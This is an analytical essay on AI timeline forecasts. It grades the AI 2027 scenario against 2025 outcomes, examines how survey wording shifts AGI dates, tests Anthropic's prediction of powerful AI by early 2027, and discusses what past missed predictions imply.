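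- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had the best AI at 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a value of $500 billion in October instead of June.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

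The summary figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures. As more data came in, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

In *AI 2027*, AI automates all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, 32 months after publication. Dividing these intervals by the pace and counting from publication gives the dates the scenario would imply if the pace never changed.

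| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

If AI progresses at 65% of the expected pace, a forecaster who keeps assuming that the rest of the scenario will go at full speed has to postpone the date by about four months every year, even though AI is steadily getting closer to the predicted outcome. It is better to correct the assumed pace once, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated that the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

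The grading is a limited test of the scenario because Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the 2025 predictions were the easy ones. *AI 2027* was controversial because of the runaway AI progress it depicts in 2027, which nobody can grade yet.

Dates that move later and then earlier look unreliable, but some movement is what a good forecaster should show. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p and revises it as news arrives, without ever making a revision that someone could have predicted beforehand. When the matter is settled, the probability will be 1 (with chance p) or 0. The total change therefore has a variance of p × (1 − p), and because unpredictable revisions are uncorrelated with one another, their squares add up to the same amount on average:

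average of the sum of (each change)² = p × (1 − p)

For a forecaster who starts at 30%, this average is 0.21. One jump from 30% to 60% adds an unremarkable 0.09. Moving between 30% and 60% five times adds 0.45, over twice the average, and would suggest that the forecaster is overreacting to news.

The AI Futures Project's published medians aren't enough to do this calculation properly. But its dates have changed direction only once since April 2025, so there is little sign of overreaction. If anything, three consecutive moves toward earlier dates suggest that it reacted too slowly, which is the mistake Todd found in his own forecasts. That evidence is weak too, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

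The swings show how imprecise the medians are. If one report can move a median by more than two years, a reader in August should not have treated the difference between 2028 and 2030 as meaningful. Lifland's 80% range in August, from 2027 to 2070, already showed this imprecision.

### How much of the disagreement is definition

Current forecasts for human-level AI or something like it differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. The table lists some of the earlier and later forecasts and what each requires.

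| Source | Milestone | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
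| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (50% chance) |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Beats 90% of professionals in every desk-based occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Does every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 (50% chance) |

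The two AI Impacts milestones show how much wording can matter. Their dates are almost 70 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so an AI that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in all three surveys and don't know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

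Forecasts for the same milestone also differed widely depending on the form of the question. Respondents asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave an average forecast of 17 years, while those asked for the chance for particular years gave 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the questions about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2047" therefore leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

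LEAP's 2050 is the median expert's forecast of when more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. To count, the AI has to be on the market and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the condition the median is in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

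The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in 2050 are 23 years apart. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, since the first system only has to do AI research. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could well arrive before 2028. On its view, going from AI research to all desk work accounts for perhaps a year of the gap. Bringing the system to market, lowering its price and convincing a majority of the panel might add a few more. Most of the gap is therefore disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

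The answers to another LEAP question confirm this, because the question leaves hardly any room for different definitions. Panelists predicted when an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. During the survey, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings, which is less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and less than ten months even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The median expert must have expected the trend to slow sharply.

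The panel made these forecasts in the spring, when it had seen neither the Navier–Stokes solution nor METR's report on Anthropic. The experts may have changed their dates since then.

### Anthropic's date

Anthropic has given an earlier date than almost anyone. In March 2025, in recommendations to the White House's science office, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from Amodei, who also described such systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed and can carry out tasks lasting weeks.

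Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turns Anthropic's description of powerful AI into a test. Powerful AI should be able to do almost all AI research without people, almost all remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction fails if AIs clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so the post assumes it meant about 50%.

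The author gave it a 6% chance. Both sides use the same definition, so they disagree only about speed. The author worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 and found that AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, then fully automate their work by December. METR's trend implied much less capable AI, with an 80% time horizon of only about three hours at the end of 2026. The author also thought AI would have to become far more capable before it could speed up research enough to make up the difference.

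AI has since moved faster than the author expected. The Mythos model passed the three-hour mark over seven months early, and Anthropic's employees were already reporting a fourfold speed-up in coding in April. But it is now December 2026, and no AI has fully automated research engineering. METR found in the autumn that the most important parts of training still depended on people, and Anthropic won't start pretraining its next model until January, so Anthropic's prediction will probably fail by Redwood's test.

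Anthropic's forecast may not be wrong by much. If Todd's rule for company leaders also holds for longer forecasts, something they expect in two years takes two to six, which would put powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2031. If it arrived late in that range, Anthropic's forecast would be wrong, but a forecast of 2050 would be wrong by much more.

### What a record of misses proves

Skeptics often point out that people have been predicting human-level AI for sixty years and have always been wrong. This is a good reason to trust such predictions less. Readers can work out how much less by looking at how a prediction changes their own estimate.

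Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a singularity within twenty years, and then hears a forecaster predict one in that time. If the forecaster makes this prediction in 80% of cases where it is true and in 20% of cases where it is false, the listener's estimate should rise to 50%. If the listener then learns from the forecaster's record that they say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, the prediction carries no information, and the estimate should return to 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the forecaster is more likely to make the prediction when it is false than when it is true.

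The record is also one-sided because, as of December 2026, a prediction of 1985 has had time to fail but a prediction of 2300 hasn't. Simon's miss doesn't help distinguish a singularity in 2027 from one in 2127, beyond the evidence that the years so far have passed without one. Aaronson gave up his guess that the singularity was centuries or millennia away long before its date could arrive.

A missed forecast can reveal little about how much time remains, as another of Simon's predictions shows. In 1958, he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1990, after decades of failed optimism about computer chess, the prediction was 22 years overdue. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, seven years later. To estimate the remaining time, a person in 1990 needed to look at how quickly chess programs were improving and how far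 they still had to go.

A prediction that an event is far off can be proven wrong only once the event has happened, so we have to look for such errors in forecasts of smaller milestones. They are now common there, as the mathematics forecasts show. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will take many decades, especially from people who made similar claims about tasks it can now do. But they don't establish that a singularity will come early, because the forecasters were most wrong about work that a computer can check and were right that AI would have little effect on the wider economy by 2026.
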